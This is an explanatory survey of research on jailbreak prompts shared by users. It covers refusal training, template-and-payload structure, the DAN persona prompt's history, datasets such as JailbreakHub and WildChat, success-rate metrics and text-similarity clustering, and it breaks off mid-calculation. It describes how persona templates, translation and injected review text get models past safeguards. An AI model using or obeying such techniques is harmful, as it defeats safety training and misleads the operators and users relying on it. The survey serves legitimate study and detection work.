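# How jailbreak prompts collected in the wild are classified

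## What is a jailbreak prompt, and why sort them into families?

A jailbreak prompt is a text written to make a language model answer a request that its safety training teaches it to refuse. A language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a language model trained further to hold a conversation. Since ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, users have written jailbreak prompts and shared them on forums, chat servers and websites. Researchers collect these prompts and sort them into families, which are groups of prompts they treat as the same kind. They use different criteria to define a family, and this causes much of the disagreement in the field.

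### How a chat model learns to refuse

Training on large amounts of text gives a model no particular tendency to decline requests. It learns to refuse during later training, which OpenAI (2022) described in its launch announcement for ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model further on them. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly a person would rate an answer, and over several rounds it adjusted the chatbot towards answers with high predicted ratings. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If trainers keep ranking a polite refusal above instructions for burglary, the chatbot becomes more likely to refuse.

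Through that procedure, the model acquires a tendency from examples rather than a programmed rule, and the tendency is not guaranteed to carry over to requests that look unlike those examples. OpenAI conceded at launch that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". It also reported that the model might claim not to know the answer to a question and then answer correctly after a slight rewording. Jailbreak prompts deliberately exploit this sensitivity to wording.

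For some years, refusal training aimed to make models either comply fully or refuse, depending on the prompt. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) concede that this can leave a model brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent, and jailbreak prompts work largely by obscuring intent. OpenAI changed its method with GPT-5. According to the company's summary of the work, also titled *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, training now penalises unsafe content in the answer, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. A model trained this way may give a cautious, general reply where an older one would have refused.

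Besides safety training, developers place filters around a model to flag inputs and outputs. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of why safety training fails, distinguishes the two, and Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a news report on the International AI Safety Report, describes the same layering. So when a prompt fails on a public chatbot, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter was triggered. Both kinds of safeguard have improved. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, credits the gains to targeted investment by companies but still calls every model's safeguards vulnerable.

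### Template and payload

Suppose a chatbot's maker has trained it never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A user asks who the murderer is in a particular book, and the chatbot declines to answer. The user then writes a page of text telling the chatbot to play a librarian in a country where everybody likes having endings spoiled, and repeats the question at the bottom.

The page about the librarian is the template, the reusable part of the jailbreak prompt. The question at the bottom is the payload, the request that the model should refuse. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, a study of software that detects jailbreak prompts, write this as

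$$x = e \,\|\, p$$

where $x$ is the whole prompt, $e$ the template (their word is "exploit"), $p$ the payload, and the double bar means that one text follows the other. Templates posted online often contain a marked blank for the payload, so that a user can fill in a request and change nothing else.

The librarian text could be used for any novel, so it is a universal jailbreak, a template meant to work with any payload. Other jailbreaks are written for one request. For example, a user might argue from details of a single plot that the death in that book was an accident, so there is no murderer to conceal. Even if the argument succeeds, it is useless for the next book. Piet and colleagues study only universal jailbreaks and believe that most jailbreaks seen in the wild so far are of this sort, though this is their judgement rather than a count. It is plausible for prompts on forums, where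 people have little reason to post a text that works once, but we can infer less from it about what people type in private.

Separating the template from the payload can help detect jailbreaks. One detection method that Piet and colleagues propose splits a suspicious prompt into its likely template and payload, attaches the template to several other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. If it does, the template is a jailbreak, whatever its wording.

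The request in a jailbreak prompt need not be dangerous. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, Metz (2023) interviewed Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had used a jailbreak prompt to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament after it had resisted making a forecast. A prompt is a jailbreak because it asks for something the model was trained to refuse, and training sometimes teaches a model to refuse harmless requests.

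### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, which is text that overrides the instructions an application or a user gave a model, whether or not the result is harmful content. Suppose a bookshop instructs its chatbot to recommend only books in stock, and somebody hides a line in an online review telling any chatbot that reads it to recommend a rival's book. If the chatbot obeys, that is prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because safety training doesn't teach models to refuse to recommend books.

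*SoK*, a survey of prompt-injection techniques (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), distinguishes jailbreaks by their goal and target, and prompt injection by how the attack works. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to obtain content the model should refuse. Prompt injection exploits the model's failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Some attacks are both, but either can occur without the other. For example, an attacker who makes a translation tool produce computer code has injected a prompt without jailbreaking the model. A user who talks a bare model, one with no application instructions, into producing forbidden content has jailbroken it without prompt injection, because there were no instructions to override.

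Usage is less consistent elsewhere. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, which he considers a different thing. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, he also faulted a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for classifying jailbreaks as direct prompt injection. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of shared jailbreaks, uses the term in a third sense. It lists prompt injection as one of several strategies inside a jailbreak prompt, meaning telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. A reader comparing two classifications has to check which meaning each one uses before concluding that they disagree.

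### What counts as "in the wild"

Jailbreak prompts are "in the wild" when ordinary users wrote them and shared or used them. This excludes the many prompts that researchers wrote for studies, and the many strings that a program found by repeatedly adjusting a text to make the model more likely to comply. Some of these strings are gibberish to a human reader.

Shen and colleagues give three reasons for studying wild prompts separately. Anyone can find them, so they may do more harm. They can be used without further optimisation. Automated methods also often start from them, so understanding wild prompts helps researchers study artificial ones. Piet and colleagues leave out optimised attacks for similar reasons, because these are less common, take more resources to run and require expertise.

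The boundary between wild prompts and other jailbreaks is slightly blurred. Metz found university professors among the people sharing jailbreaks, alongside tech workers and anonymous Reddit users, so a prompt's purpose is a better guide to whether it counts as wild than its author's profession. Generated prompts may also borrow from wild ones, and users can in turn borrow from generated prompts.

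### How the sharing began

Users began testing ChatGPT's limits within a week of its release. On 4 December 2022, Willison (2022) described the pastime of getting the chatbot to suggest crimes in *A new AI game*. Metz traces the word "jailbreak" to earlier use by owners of iPhones and similar devices, who meant getting round the maker's restrictions to install their own apps.

That same December, a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name, Walker, posted the prompt that became the standard example. It asked ChatGPT to adopt a persona named DAN, for "Do Anything Now", that was not bound by the usual rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) reports that the post rose to the top of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, and that within days some users found the prompt had stopped working. They suspected that OpenAI had intervened, though the company declined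 to comment on DAN. Others reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Version 5.0, which added a game of points and penalties, went viral in February 2023.

The problem of classification already appears in this early history. DAN 2.0 and DAN 5.0 could be counted as one jailbreak or two. They share a name, a persona and some text, but the later version contains a device that the original lacked.

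People soon created online spaces dedicated to jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues report that a Reddit forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks attracted 12,800 members in six months, and servers on the chat platform Discord opened channels for collecting prompts. Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, set up the website Jailbreak Chat with prompts from Reddit and elsewhere, including some of his own. Metz reports that visitors could add prompts and vote them up or down based on how well they worked. Sources disagree about when the site stopped being updated. Shen and colleagues saw no updates after May 2023, while Piet and colleagues say that it was maintained into 2024. The prompts also spread well beyond the site, and Shen and colleagues' collection, which runs to December 2023, holds 1,405 jailbreak prompts.

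### Measuring success

Votes on a website are a crude measure of whether a prompt works. Researchers use the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model gives the answer it should have refused:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attempts in which the model gives the answer it should have refused}}{\text{all attempts with the jailbreak prompt}}$$

The figure means little without a second one, the baseline rate, which records how often the model answers the same requests with no jailbreak prompt at all:

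$$\text{baseline rate} = \frac{\text{attempts in which the model answers the bare request}}{\text{all attempts with the bare request}}$$

Jailbreak prompts can raise or lower the share of forbidden questions a model answers. Shen and colleagues put questions from 13 forbidden subject areas to six models, with and without jailbreak prompts. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answered 5.3% of questions about illegal activity without the prompts and 51.7% with them. For questions about political lobbying, the rate fell from 96.7% to 89.6% when the prompts were added. The model had rarely refused these questions on their own, and some of the prompts suited the topic so badly that they caused refusals.

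Comparing models by ASR alone is misleading in the same way. The prompts added about one percentage point on Dolly, a small open model, and more than 27 on GPT-3.5, even though the average ASR was higher on Dolly (87.0%, against 68.5%). Without a jailbreak prompt, Dolly already answered 85.7% of the questions, while GPT-3.5 answered 41.0%.

Testing a jailbreak prompt also requires deciding what counts as an answer. Shen and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of the topic was a failure. Safe-completion training makes this harder to judge because it encourages partial replies that fall between an answer and a refusal.

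### What a classification is for

One use of sorting prompts into families is to check what a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts, covers. A model can score well simply because the benchmark contains few prompts of the kind that would defeat it. Damianakis and Psounis sorted thousands of prompt injections by how they were constructed and found that widely used benchmarks test only part of the range. They also found that attackers in an open competition favoured methods that curated benchmarks underrepresent. Counting the test prompts would not have revealed this gap. The finding does not directly apply to jailbreaks, but they can be sorted and checked in the same way.

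Sorting jailbreaks into families can also help people who run detectors, programs that read incoming prompts and flag the jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month dataset and didn't update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months because of distribution shift, a change over time in the kinds of prompts that appear. Their detector only sorts prompts into jailbreak and benign, and retraining it every week on its own labels kept it accurate without any list of families. With such a list, though, an operator can see whether the missed prompts are rewordings of old templates, which retraining handles well, or something new, which it may not.

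Tracking how jailbreak prompts change over time also depends on sorting them into families. A claim such as "persona prompts are in decline" requires someone to have defined a persona prompt and applied that definition to both old and new prompts.

Here the trouble with the word "family" begins, and the detective-novel chatbot shows it most simply. Suppose there are four jailbreak prompts:

- the original librarian text;
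- a copy that changes the librarian to a bookseller and leaves nearly everything else alone;
- a freshly written text, sharing no sentences with the others, in which the chatbot plays a retired detective;
- the bare question about the murderer, translated into a language that few of the trainers' examples used.

A researcher who groups prompts by shared wording puts the librarian and the bookseller together and leaves the other two separate. One who groups by shared technique, meaning a recognisable device such as a persona, adds the retired detective to that pair. One who groups by shared cause might put all four in a single family, on the theory that they all work because they look unlike the requests used to train the model to refuse. A researcher with a different theory of the cause would divide them again.

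All of these approaches are in use. Shen and colleagues link prompts with similar text and get 131 groups, most of them tiny. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections into six classes by the mechanism that subverts the model, and they count more than a dozen earlier taxonomies of jailbreaks and injections built on incompatible principles. The groups from one approach do not fit neatly within the groups from another. A single prompt may combine a persona with false claims about the model and a demand that it always answer, so a family with uniform wording can contain mixed techniques, and the same persona can appear in families that share almost no sentences.

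## Where do the collections come from, and what do they miss?

Much of the research on wild jailbreak prompts draws on one collection, JailbreakHub, which Shen and colleagues assembled from prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Researchers also use archived copies of Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors voted on prompts, and logs of conversations with chatbots. A study can find a family of prompts only if its collection includes examples, so the families it finds depend on where and how the prompts were collected.

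### How Shen and colleagues built JailbreakHub

Shen and colleagues began with places where people share all kinds of prompts, including harmless ones. On Reddit, they ranked forums (subreddits) by the number of posts containing the word "ChatGPT" and chose three: r/ChatGPT, the largest, with 2.3 million accounts; r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, for sharing prompts in general; and r/ChatGPTJailbreak, for sharing jailbreaks. They downloaded 168,687 posts from two archives of Reddit data. The posts included news, feedback and forum rules, so they used flairs, the tags that users attach to their own posts, to find the prompts. They counted a post in the first two subreddits as a possible jailbreak if it had the flair "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas", and counted every post in r/ChatGPTJailbreak. They then used a program to extract the prompts based on the layouts people normally use to share them,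 and two of the researchers independently reviewed the results.

Discord was harder to search because its servers are closed to anyone without an invitation. Shen and colleagues searched Disboard, a public directory of servers, for "ChatGPT" and inspected the 20 results with the most members. Six of these servers had channels for collecting prompts. The researchers took every post from those channels up to 25 December 2023 and again relied on tags such as "Jailbreak" and "Bypass".

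The researchers also collected prompts from three websites. AIPRM is a browser extension with a library of prompts, FlowGPT is a site where users upload and tag prompts, and Jailbreak Chat listed only jailbreaks. The last two of the 14 sources were existing datasets of user-written prompts. The datasets had no tags, so two of the researchers picked out the jailbreaks themselves.

| Source | Dates | Prompts | Jailbreak prompts | What marked a jailbreak |
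|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChatGPT | Feb–Nov 2023 | 176 | 176 | Flair |
| r/ChatGPTPromptGenius | Dec 2022–Nov 2023 | 654 | 24 | Flair |
| r/ChatGPTJailbreak | Feb–Nov 2023 | 225 | 225 | Any prompt posted there |
| Six Discord servers | Dec 2022–Dec 2023 | 1,106 | 469 | Tags |
| AIPRM | Jan–Jun 2023 | 3,930 | 25 | The word "jailbreak" in the entry |
| FlowGPT | Dec 2022–Dec 2023 | 8,754 | 405 | Tag |
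| Jailbreak Chat | Feb–May 2023 | 79 | 79 | Any prompt listed there |
| Two open datasets | Undated | 216 | 2 | Authors' judgement |
| Total | | 15,140 | 1,405 | |

Jailbreaks make up 9.3% of the collected prompts, but this figure doesn't measure how common they are among shared prompts. All 176 prompts from r/ChatGPT are jailbreaks because Shen and colleagues kept only posts with a jailbreak flair. AIPRM added thousands of ordinary prompts and almost no jailbreaks, and without it the share would be 12.3%.

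Users' labels can be wrong, so Shen and colleagues drew 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 regular ones at random and had three people label each of them. They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925. This statistic measures how far several labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average share of pairs of labellers who gave a prompt the same label, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share that would match if everyone labelled at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the labels split evenly between jailbreak and regular, $\bar{P}_e$ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.925 means that pairs of labellers agreed about 96% of the time.

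That kappa is very high, but it measures how much the labellers agreed with one another. Three people could agree perfectly that a post tagged as a jailbreak isn't one. To judge the tags, we would need to know how often the labellers overruled them, which kappa doesn't measure.

### What the relabelling removed

Piet and colleagues examined the labels more closely because their detector needed universal jailbreaks with accurate dates. They took 3,219 entries marked as jailbreaks in JailbreakHub and removed duplicates by comparing source and timestamp, which left 2,674. They divided these into three groups.

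| Group | Entries | Kept as universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompts from FlowGPT, found by keyword | 1,036 | 0 |
| Prompts with stock phrases typical of universal jailbreaks, then checked by hand | 318 | 223 templates |
| Everything else, labelled by hand | 1,320 | 643 templates, 72 templates with a payload |
| Total | 2,674 | 866 templates, 72 templates with a payload |

The role-play prompts were mostly long stories meant to draw explicit content out of weakly trained models. They failed the universality test because users couldn't attach a different request to them. When Piet and colleagues labelled the last group by hand, they also found harmful requests with no jailbreak, harmless or borderline prompts, and instructions for using a prompt.

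They kept 938 entries in all, but their text reports 900 confirmed jailbreaks. The most likely reason is rounding, since they also report 3,900 prompts in their whole jailbreak set, which combines these entries with 3,000 prompts sampled from Jailbreak Chat.

Piet and colleagues' starting figure of 3,219 is harder to explain. It is more than twice Shen and colleagues' 1,405, even though it covers a shorter period and leaves out Jailbreak Chat. Repeated entries may account for some of the excess. Shen and colleagues counted unique prompts, but they released their collection in two snapshots, both of which *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses, and merging the snapshots could count a prompt twice. But Shen and colleagues list 405 jailbreaks from FlowGPT, so counting each one twice would give only 810, and Piet and colleagues discarded 1,036 prompts from FlowGPT alone. Piet and colleagues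 probably worked from a larger set of FlowGPT prompts than the published count covers, though they don't explain the difference.

Piet and colleagues kept 35% of the deduplicated entries. This does not mean that 65% of Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks are false, because the two lists differ and the two teams asked different questions. A story written to get one explicit scene from a model that should refuse it is a jailbreak prompt, but not a universal one. Shen and colleagues' labellers could therefore agree almost perfectly on a set that Piet and colleagues found unsuitable for training a detector. The harmless prompts and usage notes are errors, but Piet and colleagues removed the largest group, the FlowGPT role-play, because they used a narrower definition.

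Researchers have to choose between these definitions before grouping JailbreakHub's prompts into families. If they include the FlowGPT stories, role-play will look like a much larger part of jailbreaking than if they count only templates that people reuse for many requests.

### Shared prompts and prompts in use

Researchers check conversation logs to see whether anyone used a prompt, because a forum post shows only that somebody thought it was worth sharing. The two largest public logs each hold about a million conversations.

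To gather the first, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, ran two free chatbots, one on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, and asked users to consent to the publication of their conversations. No account was necessary. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they recorded 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. Many of the jailbreak prompts in the log were exact copies of texts circulating online, so forum collections do capture some of what people use. Zhao and colleagues counted the seven most prominent:

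| Prompt | Occurrences | Users | Occurrences per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 |

DAN had the most users by a wide margin, but Narotica appeared far more often because a couple of hundred people kept returning to it. Forum data can't show this difference, since a post counts once however often its readers use the prompt. Several names in the table also suggest what people wanted. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags messages by type of harm, classed 88.5% of the toxic user messages in WildChat as sexual.

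This count covers only prompts that were already well known enough to recognise. Piet and colleagues looked for jailbreaks of any kind in a sample of WildChat that they meant to use as harmless data. They fed every prompt to Mistral, a small open model, and ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the replies. The tool flagged the replies to about 1,200 prompts. They read those prompts by hand and found 54 jailbreaks, roughly 0.3% of the sample. They kept the remaining 19,650 prompts as benign.

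The true share is probably higher, because a jailbreak that failed on Mistral or carried a harmless payload would have stayed among the benign prompts. The seven prompts in Zhao and colleagues' table occur 9,845 times, which is nearly 1% of conversations if each occurrence is in a different one. When a few hundred heavy users produce most of the occurrences, an estimate also depends a good deal on which of them are sampled.

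The other large log, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), contains a million conversations collected between April and August 2023 from a website where visitors could chat with 25 models and compare them. Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the moderation tool flagged any user message in it, and as a success if the tool flagged any reply by the model. Neither test requires a jailbreak prompt. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, which had little or no safety-related training. A user who wanted something explicit from it could usually just ask, so the 13,463 successes from 15,925 attempts on that model must include many requests made without a jailbreak prompt.

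Zheng and colleagues found batches of near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted, and they left duplicates in the dataset. A user message was flagged in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B and in 3% of those with Vicuna-13B. A difference that large between two sizes of the same model suggests that a few people or scripts produced many of the flagged conversations.

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) pooled both logs with four smaller datasets, for a total of 2.2 million conversations. They too defined jailbreaks by toxicity. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's side and the model's side scored as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's side did. They found 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures.

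They then asked whether jailbreak attempts are more complex than ordinary conversation, using measures such as length, vocabulary and how well the text compresses. They compared the groups with Cliff's delta,

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

which is the chance that a random conversation from one group scores higher than a random one from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016, close to nothing, and the largest was 0.20, for length. Creo and colleagues concluded that users are stuck at a low ceiling of complexity and that talk of an escalating arms race is mistaken.

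The definition weakens that conclusion. An insult or a crude request counts as an attempted jailbreak, while a carefully worded template may not count if the harmful request inside it is phrased politely. Plain rude messages are simple, so a group containing many of them will look simple too. Shen and colleagues, who collected templates, found that jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), 1.5 times the length of regular prompts. The two results are compatible if most toxic conversations contain no template. Creo and colleagues' finding therefore describes people who send toxic messages to chatbots and is weak evidence about the people who write jailbreaks.

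Another weakness of all the logs is that their users knew they were being recorded. Zhao and colleagues required explicit consent, which probably put off some people with something to hide. Their service was free and needed no account, which may have attracted others who feared losing their OpenAI account. The net effect is hard to guess, but the way people come to appear in a dataset clearly matters. The moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to publish.

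### Which way the gaps push the results

Relying on users' tags favours named, elaborate prompts over small rewordings. Somebody who tags a post "Jailbreak" usually offers a finished template, often with a name and a version number. A person who discovers that a slight rewording gets an answer may mention it in an untagged comment, which Shen and colleagues' method would miss. One of the two Reddit flairs, "Bypass & Personas", also selected for personas directly, but the effect can't be large, because the two subreddits where flairs determined the selection supplied only 200 of the 1,405 prompts.

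Popular prompts are easier to find than unpopular ones, because people copy them from site to site and they outlast deletions. Shen and colleagues' collection does contain many obscure prompts. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, and comments under the posts often debated whether the prompt worked at all. Jailbreak Chat is more selective, since its operators vetted submissions before listing them, and Piet and colleagues' use of the site strengthens the effect. They recovered 188 archived snapshots of the site, found 76 usable templates, and simulated which of these people would have used each day. Half of their imagined users are novices, who pick a template in proportion to its net votes $v_i$ (upvotes minus downvotes). The other half are experienced users, who follow whatever is gaining votes fastest:

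$$\phi_i^{\text{novice}} = \max(v_i, 0), \qquad \phi_i^{\text{experienced}} = \max\!\left(\frac{dv_i}{dt}, 0\right)$$

A template's chance of selection is its weight $\phi_i$ divided by the sum of all weights. Piet and colleagues drew ten templates a day for ten months and added a different harmful request from existing datasets to each, which gave 3,000 prompts.

More than three-quarters of the jailbreaks in JailbreaksOverTime repeat one of 76 templates, with payloads that the original users never typed. Piet and colleagues' model of user choice is sensible, and they state its assumptions openly, but it leaves out users who write their own prompts and users who stick with a favourite after others have moved on, as Narotica's users seem to have done. Jailbreaks will be easier to detect in this dataset than in real traffic, because their templates have usually appeared before. Studies of surviving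 prompts will also tend to overstate how well jailbreaks work and how long they last, since failed prompts disappear first.

Collections also miss prompts that are kept secret on invite-only servers. Some Discord users explicitly asked others not to repost their jailbreaks in public because they feared that developers would notice. Shen and colleagues could only see servers that advertised in a directory, had many members and kept a channel for prompts, so the most secretive groups are almost certainly missing. Some prompts may therefore be older than their first recorded date. The missing prompts may also work better than the collected ones if secrecy does protect them from developers.

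Language is another gap. Shen and colleagues searched with English tags and keywords, and other collections are also mostly in English. English accounts for 92% of the messages in ShareGPT and 78% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat is more mixed, with 53% English, 13% Chinese and 12% Russian. An English-language collection will undercount jailbreaks that depend on another language, or on a persona that only speakers of that language would recognise. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap with 609 prompts built from conversations that users had posted on a Korean forum similar to Reddit. The users were trying to test a social chatbot designed for companionship, tame it, or start sexual conversations with it. These conversations are very different from pasting DAN into ChatGPT, and a scheme based on English templates might have no category for them.

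Choi and colleagues' set is also unusual in its target. Shen and colleagues used the word "ChatGPT" to choose both subreddits and Discord servers, so most of what they found was bound to be about ChatGPT. FlowGPT is a partial check, because uploaders must say which model each prompt is for. They named GPT-3.5 for 90% of the jailbreak prompts and GPT-4 for another 3%. That was perhaps a fair picture of 2023, when ChatGPT dominated the market, but it means the families reflect one company's products. Some templates refer to ChatGPT's supposed developer mode or to the date at which its training data ended, which makes little sense for another model. Researchers who test such prompts on other models may underestimate how vulnerable those models are to prompts written specifically for them.

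The role-play sites may cause the most trouble for any history of jailbreaking, because their share of the collection changed over time. Websites supplied more than 75% of JailbreakHub's jailbreak prompts after September 2023. By then FlowGPT was the only website still contributing, since the entries from AIPRM stop in June and those from Jailbreak Chat in May. Two of Shen and colleagues' large groups appear only on FlowGPT, and one of these consists of prompts that make the model answer in the form of a story. If narrative prompts seem to take over in late 2023, users may have changed their methods, or the collection may have come to depend on a site full of fiction. Pooled totals can't separate these explanations, but comparing prompts within a single source over time would.

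### Where the sources stand now

Although Jailbreak Chat is no longer maintained, its prompts survive in the snapshots that Piet and colleagues used, on the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

FlowGPT's current role as a source of jailbreak prompts is unclear. Shen and colleagues reported the jailbreak prompts to its security team, which began an investigation. The latest FlowGPT prompts in their collection date from December 2023.

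The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 accounts when Shen and colleagues described it. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported that Reddit banned it without warning on 18 December 2025, when it had over 229,000 users. The notice cited Reddit's Rule 8, which prohibits interfering with the normal use of the site, and some members moved to Discord. This account comes from a single outlet and was written within hours of the ban. If it is right, the subreddit had grown about seventeenfold since Shen and colleagues sampled it, and JailbreakHub contains nothing from its last two years.

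A successor to JailbreakHub would be harder to build today. IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules* reports that in 2026 Reddit was gradually restricting the public interface that programs use to read its posts, and had already blocked public internet archives. Shen and colleagues took their Reddit posts from archives, and Piet and colleagues could reconstruct Jailbreak Chat only because an archive had copied it. Prompts are also moving from a public forum to Discord servers that researchers need an invitation to enter. As a result, fewer prompts will turn up in public searches, which could easily be mistaken for a decline in jailbreaking.

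No collection from 2025 or 2026 has clearly taken JailbreakHub's place. JailbreakDB, introduced in *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025), is far larger, with 445,752 jailbreak prompts, but it merges 48 existing sources. A prompt's source label may name a dataset, an aggregate of datasets or an attack method, so the collection mixes wild prompts with ones that researchers generated. Its size is therefore weak evidence that it covers what users have been writing lately. PrompTrend, a monitoring project from 2025, gathered new prompts from online communities, but on a much smaller scale than JailbreakHub.

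Some researchers have stopped using public sharing sites. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws its 28 jailbreaks from submissions to the AI company Anthropic's bug bounty programme, from testers at the British and American AI safety institutes, and from published papers. Most come from experienced people attacking safeguards in actual use, so they are a better guide than publicly shared prompts to what a skilled attacker can do against a current model, but a poor guide to what ordinary users share. Several of the sources are also private, so outsiders can't check how representative the selection is.

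Other studies still use prompts from 2023. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) relies on Shen and colleagues' 1,405 prompts and 78 that Liu and colleagues sorted by hand, though it also labels some newer prompts to extend the categories. (Yu and colleagues' hand-sorted set of 448 is the other small collection in common use.) *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (October 2026) studies small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It tests them on 261 ways of wrapping a harmful request, taken from Shen and colleagues' two snapshots, one other public dataset and four encodings from earlier research. Developers have had almost three years to train models and filters against the public templates in that set, so a safeguard that stops those templates may do worse against the prompts people now share on Discord.

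## How does software group prompts into families?

Software can group prompts by comparing their wording or their meaning. Shen and colleagues compared the wording of the 1,405 jailbreak prompts in JailbreakHub and found 131 groups, which they call communities. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang and colleagues used a language model to pick out the techniques in prompts from chat logs, then grouped the techniques by meaning into 5,688 groups. The counts differ so much mainly because Jiang and colleagues grouped individual techniques rather than whole prompts.

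### Measuring how alike two texts are

Shen and colleagues started with edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. For example, turning "cat" into "carts" takes two insertions, so the distance is 2.

A program finds the distance by working up from the beginnings of the two texts. Let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of text $a$ and the first $j$ characters of text $b$. Then $d(i,0)=i$, $d(0,j)=j$, and otherwise

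$$d(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} d(i-1,j) + 1 & \text{(delete a character)} \\ d(i,j-1) + 1 & \text{(insert a character)} \\ d(i-1,j-1) + [a_i \neq b_j] & \text{(replace or keep)} \end{cases}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. The program fills in a table of distances, and the last entry is the distance between the full texts.

A hundred changes would transform a two-line prompt but barely affect a two-page one, so the raw distance needs adjusting for length. Shen and colleagues converted distances into similarity scores. They don't state their formula, but a common one is

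$$s(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\text{distance between } a \text{ and } b}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

which gives 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts that have no characters to keep.

Shen and colleagues examined the distribution of similarity scores and linked two prompts if their score exceeded 0.5. Only 0.457% of the 986,310 possible pairs among 1,405 prompts did, which gives about 4,500 links, or six or seven per prompt on average. The prompts and links form a graph, a network of points with lines between some of them. The approach came from earlier work on antisemitism online.

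### A small example

Suppose that users of the detective-novel chatbot send it five messages:

- A: "name the killer"
- B: "name the killers"
- C: "name the kitten"
- D: "who is the killer"
- E: "who did it"

The table gives the edit distance for each pair, with the similarity in brackets.

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (0.94) | 3 (0.80) | 6 (0.65) | 12 (0.20) |
| B | | 4 (0.75) | 7 (0.59) | 13 (0.19) |
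| C | | | 9 (0.47) | 11 (0.27) |
| D | | | | 11 (0.35) |

With a threshold of 0.5, there are five links: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. C and D have no direct link, but both link to A and B, so the first four messages form one group and E stays on its own. This is a poor way to group the messages by meaning. E asks the same question as A and D but shares little of their wording. C asks about a kitten but joins the murder questions because "killer" and "kitten" differ by three letters.

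Raising the threshold to 0.7 makes the grouping worse, because D drops out even though it makes the same request as A, while the kitten message stays. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds the links C–D and D–E, which connects all five messages, directly or through others. If we treated every connected set as a family, there would be only one family.

Long chains like this are common in large graphs, so Shen and colleagues used an algorithm that can divide a connected set. It would split the example into two groups, A–B–C and D–E.

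### Modularity and the Louvain algorithm

The algorithm looks for groups with many links inside them and few links between them. Modularity scores a proposed division. It takes the share of links that fall inside the groups and subtracts the share we would expect if the links were random but each point kept its number of links:

$$Q = \sum_{c} \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{K_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

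Here $m$ is the number of links in the whole graph, $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$, and $K_c$ is the sum of the link counts of the group's members. Shen and colleagues gave each link a weight equal to the similarity of the two prompts it joins, so their three quantities are total weights. The example counts every link as 1 to keep the arithmetic short, and the weights would lead to the same groups.

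At a threshold of 0.3, the five messages have seven links. Putting all of them in one group gives $7/7 - (14/14)^2 = 0$. Separating only E gives

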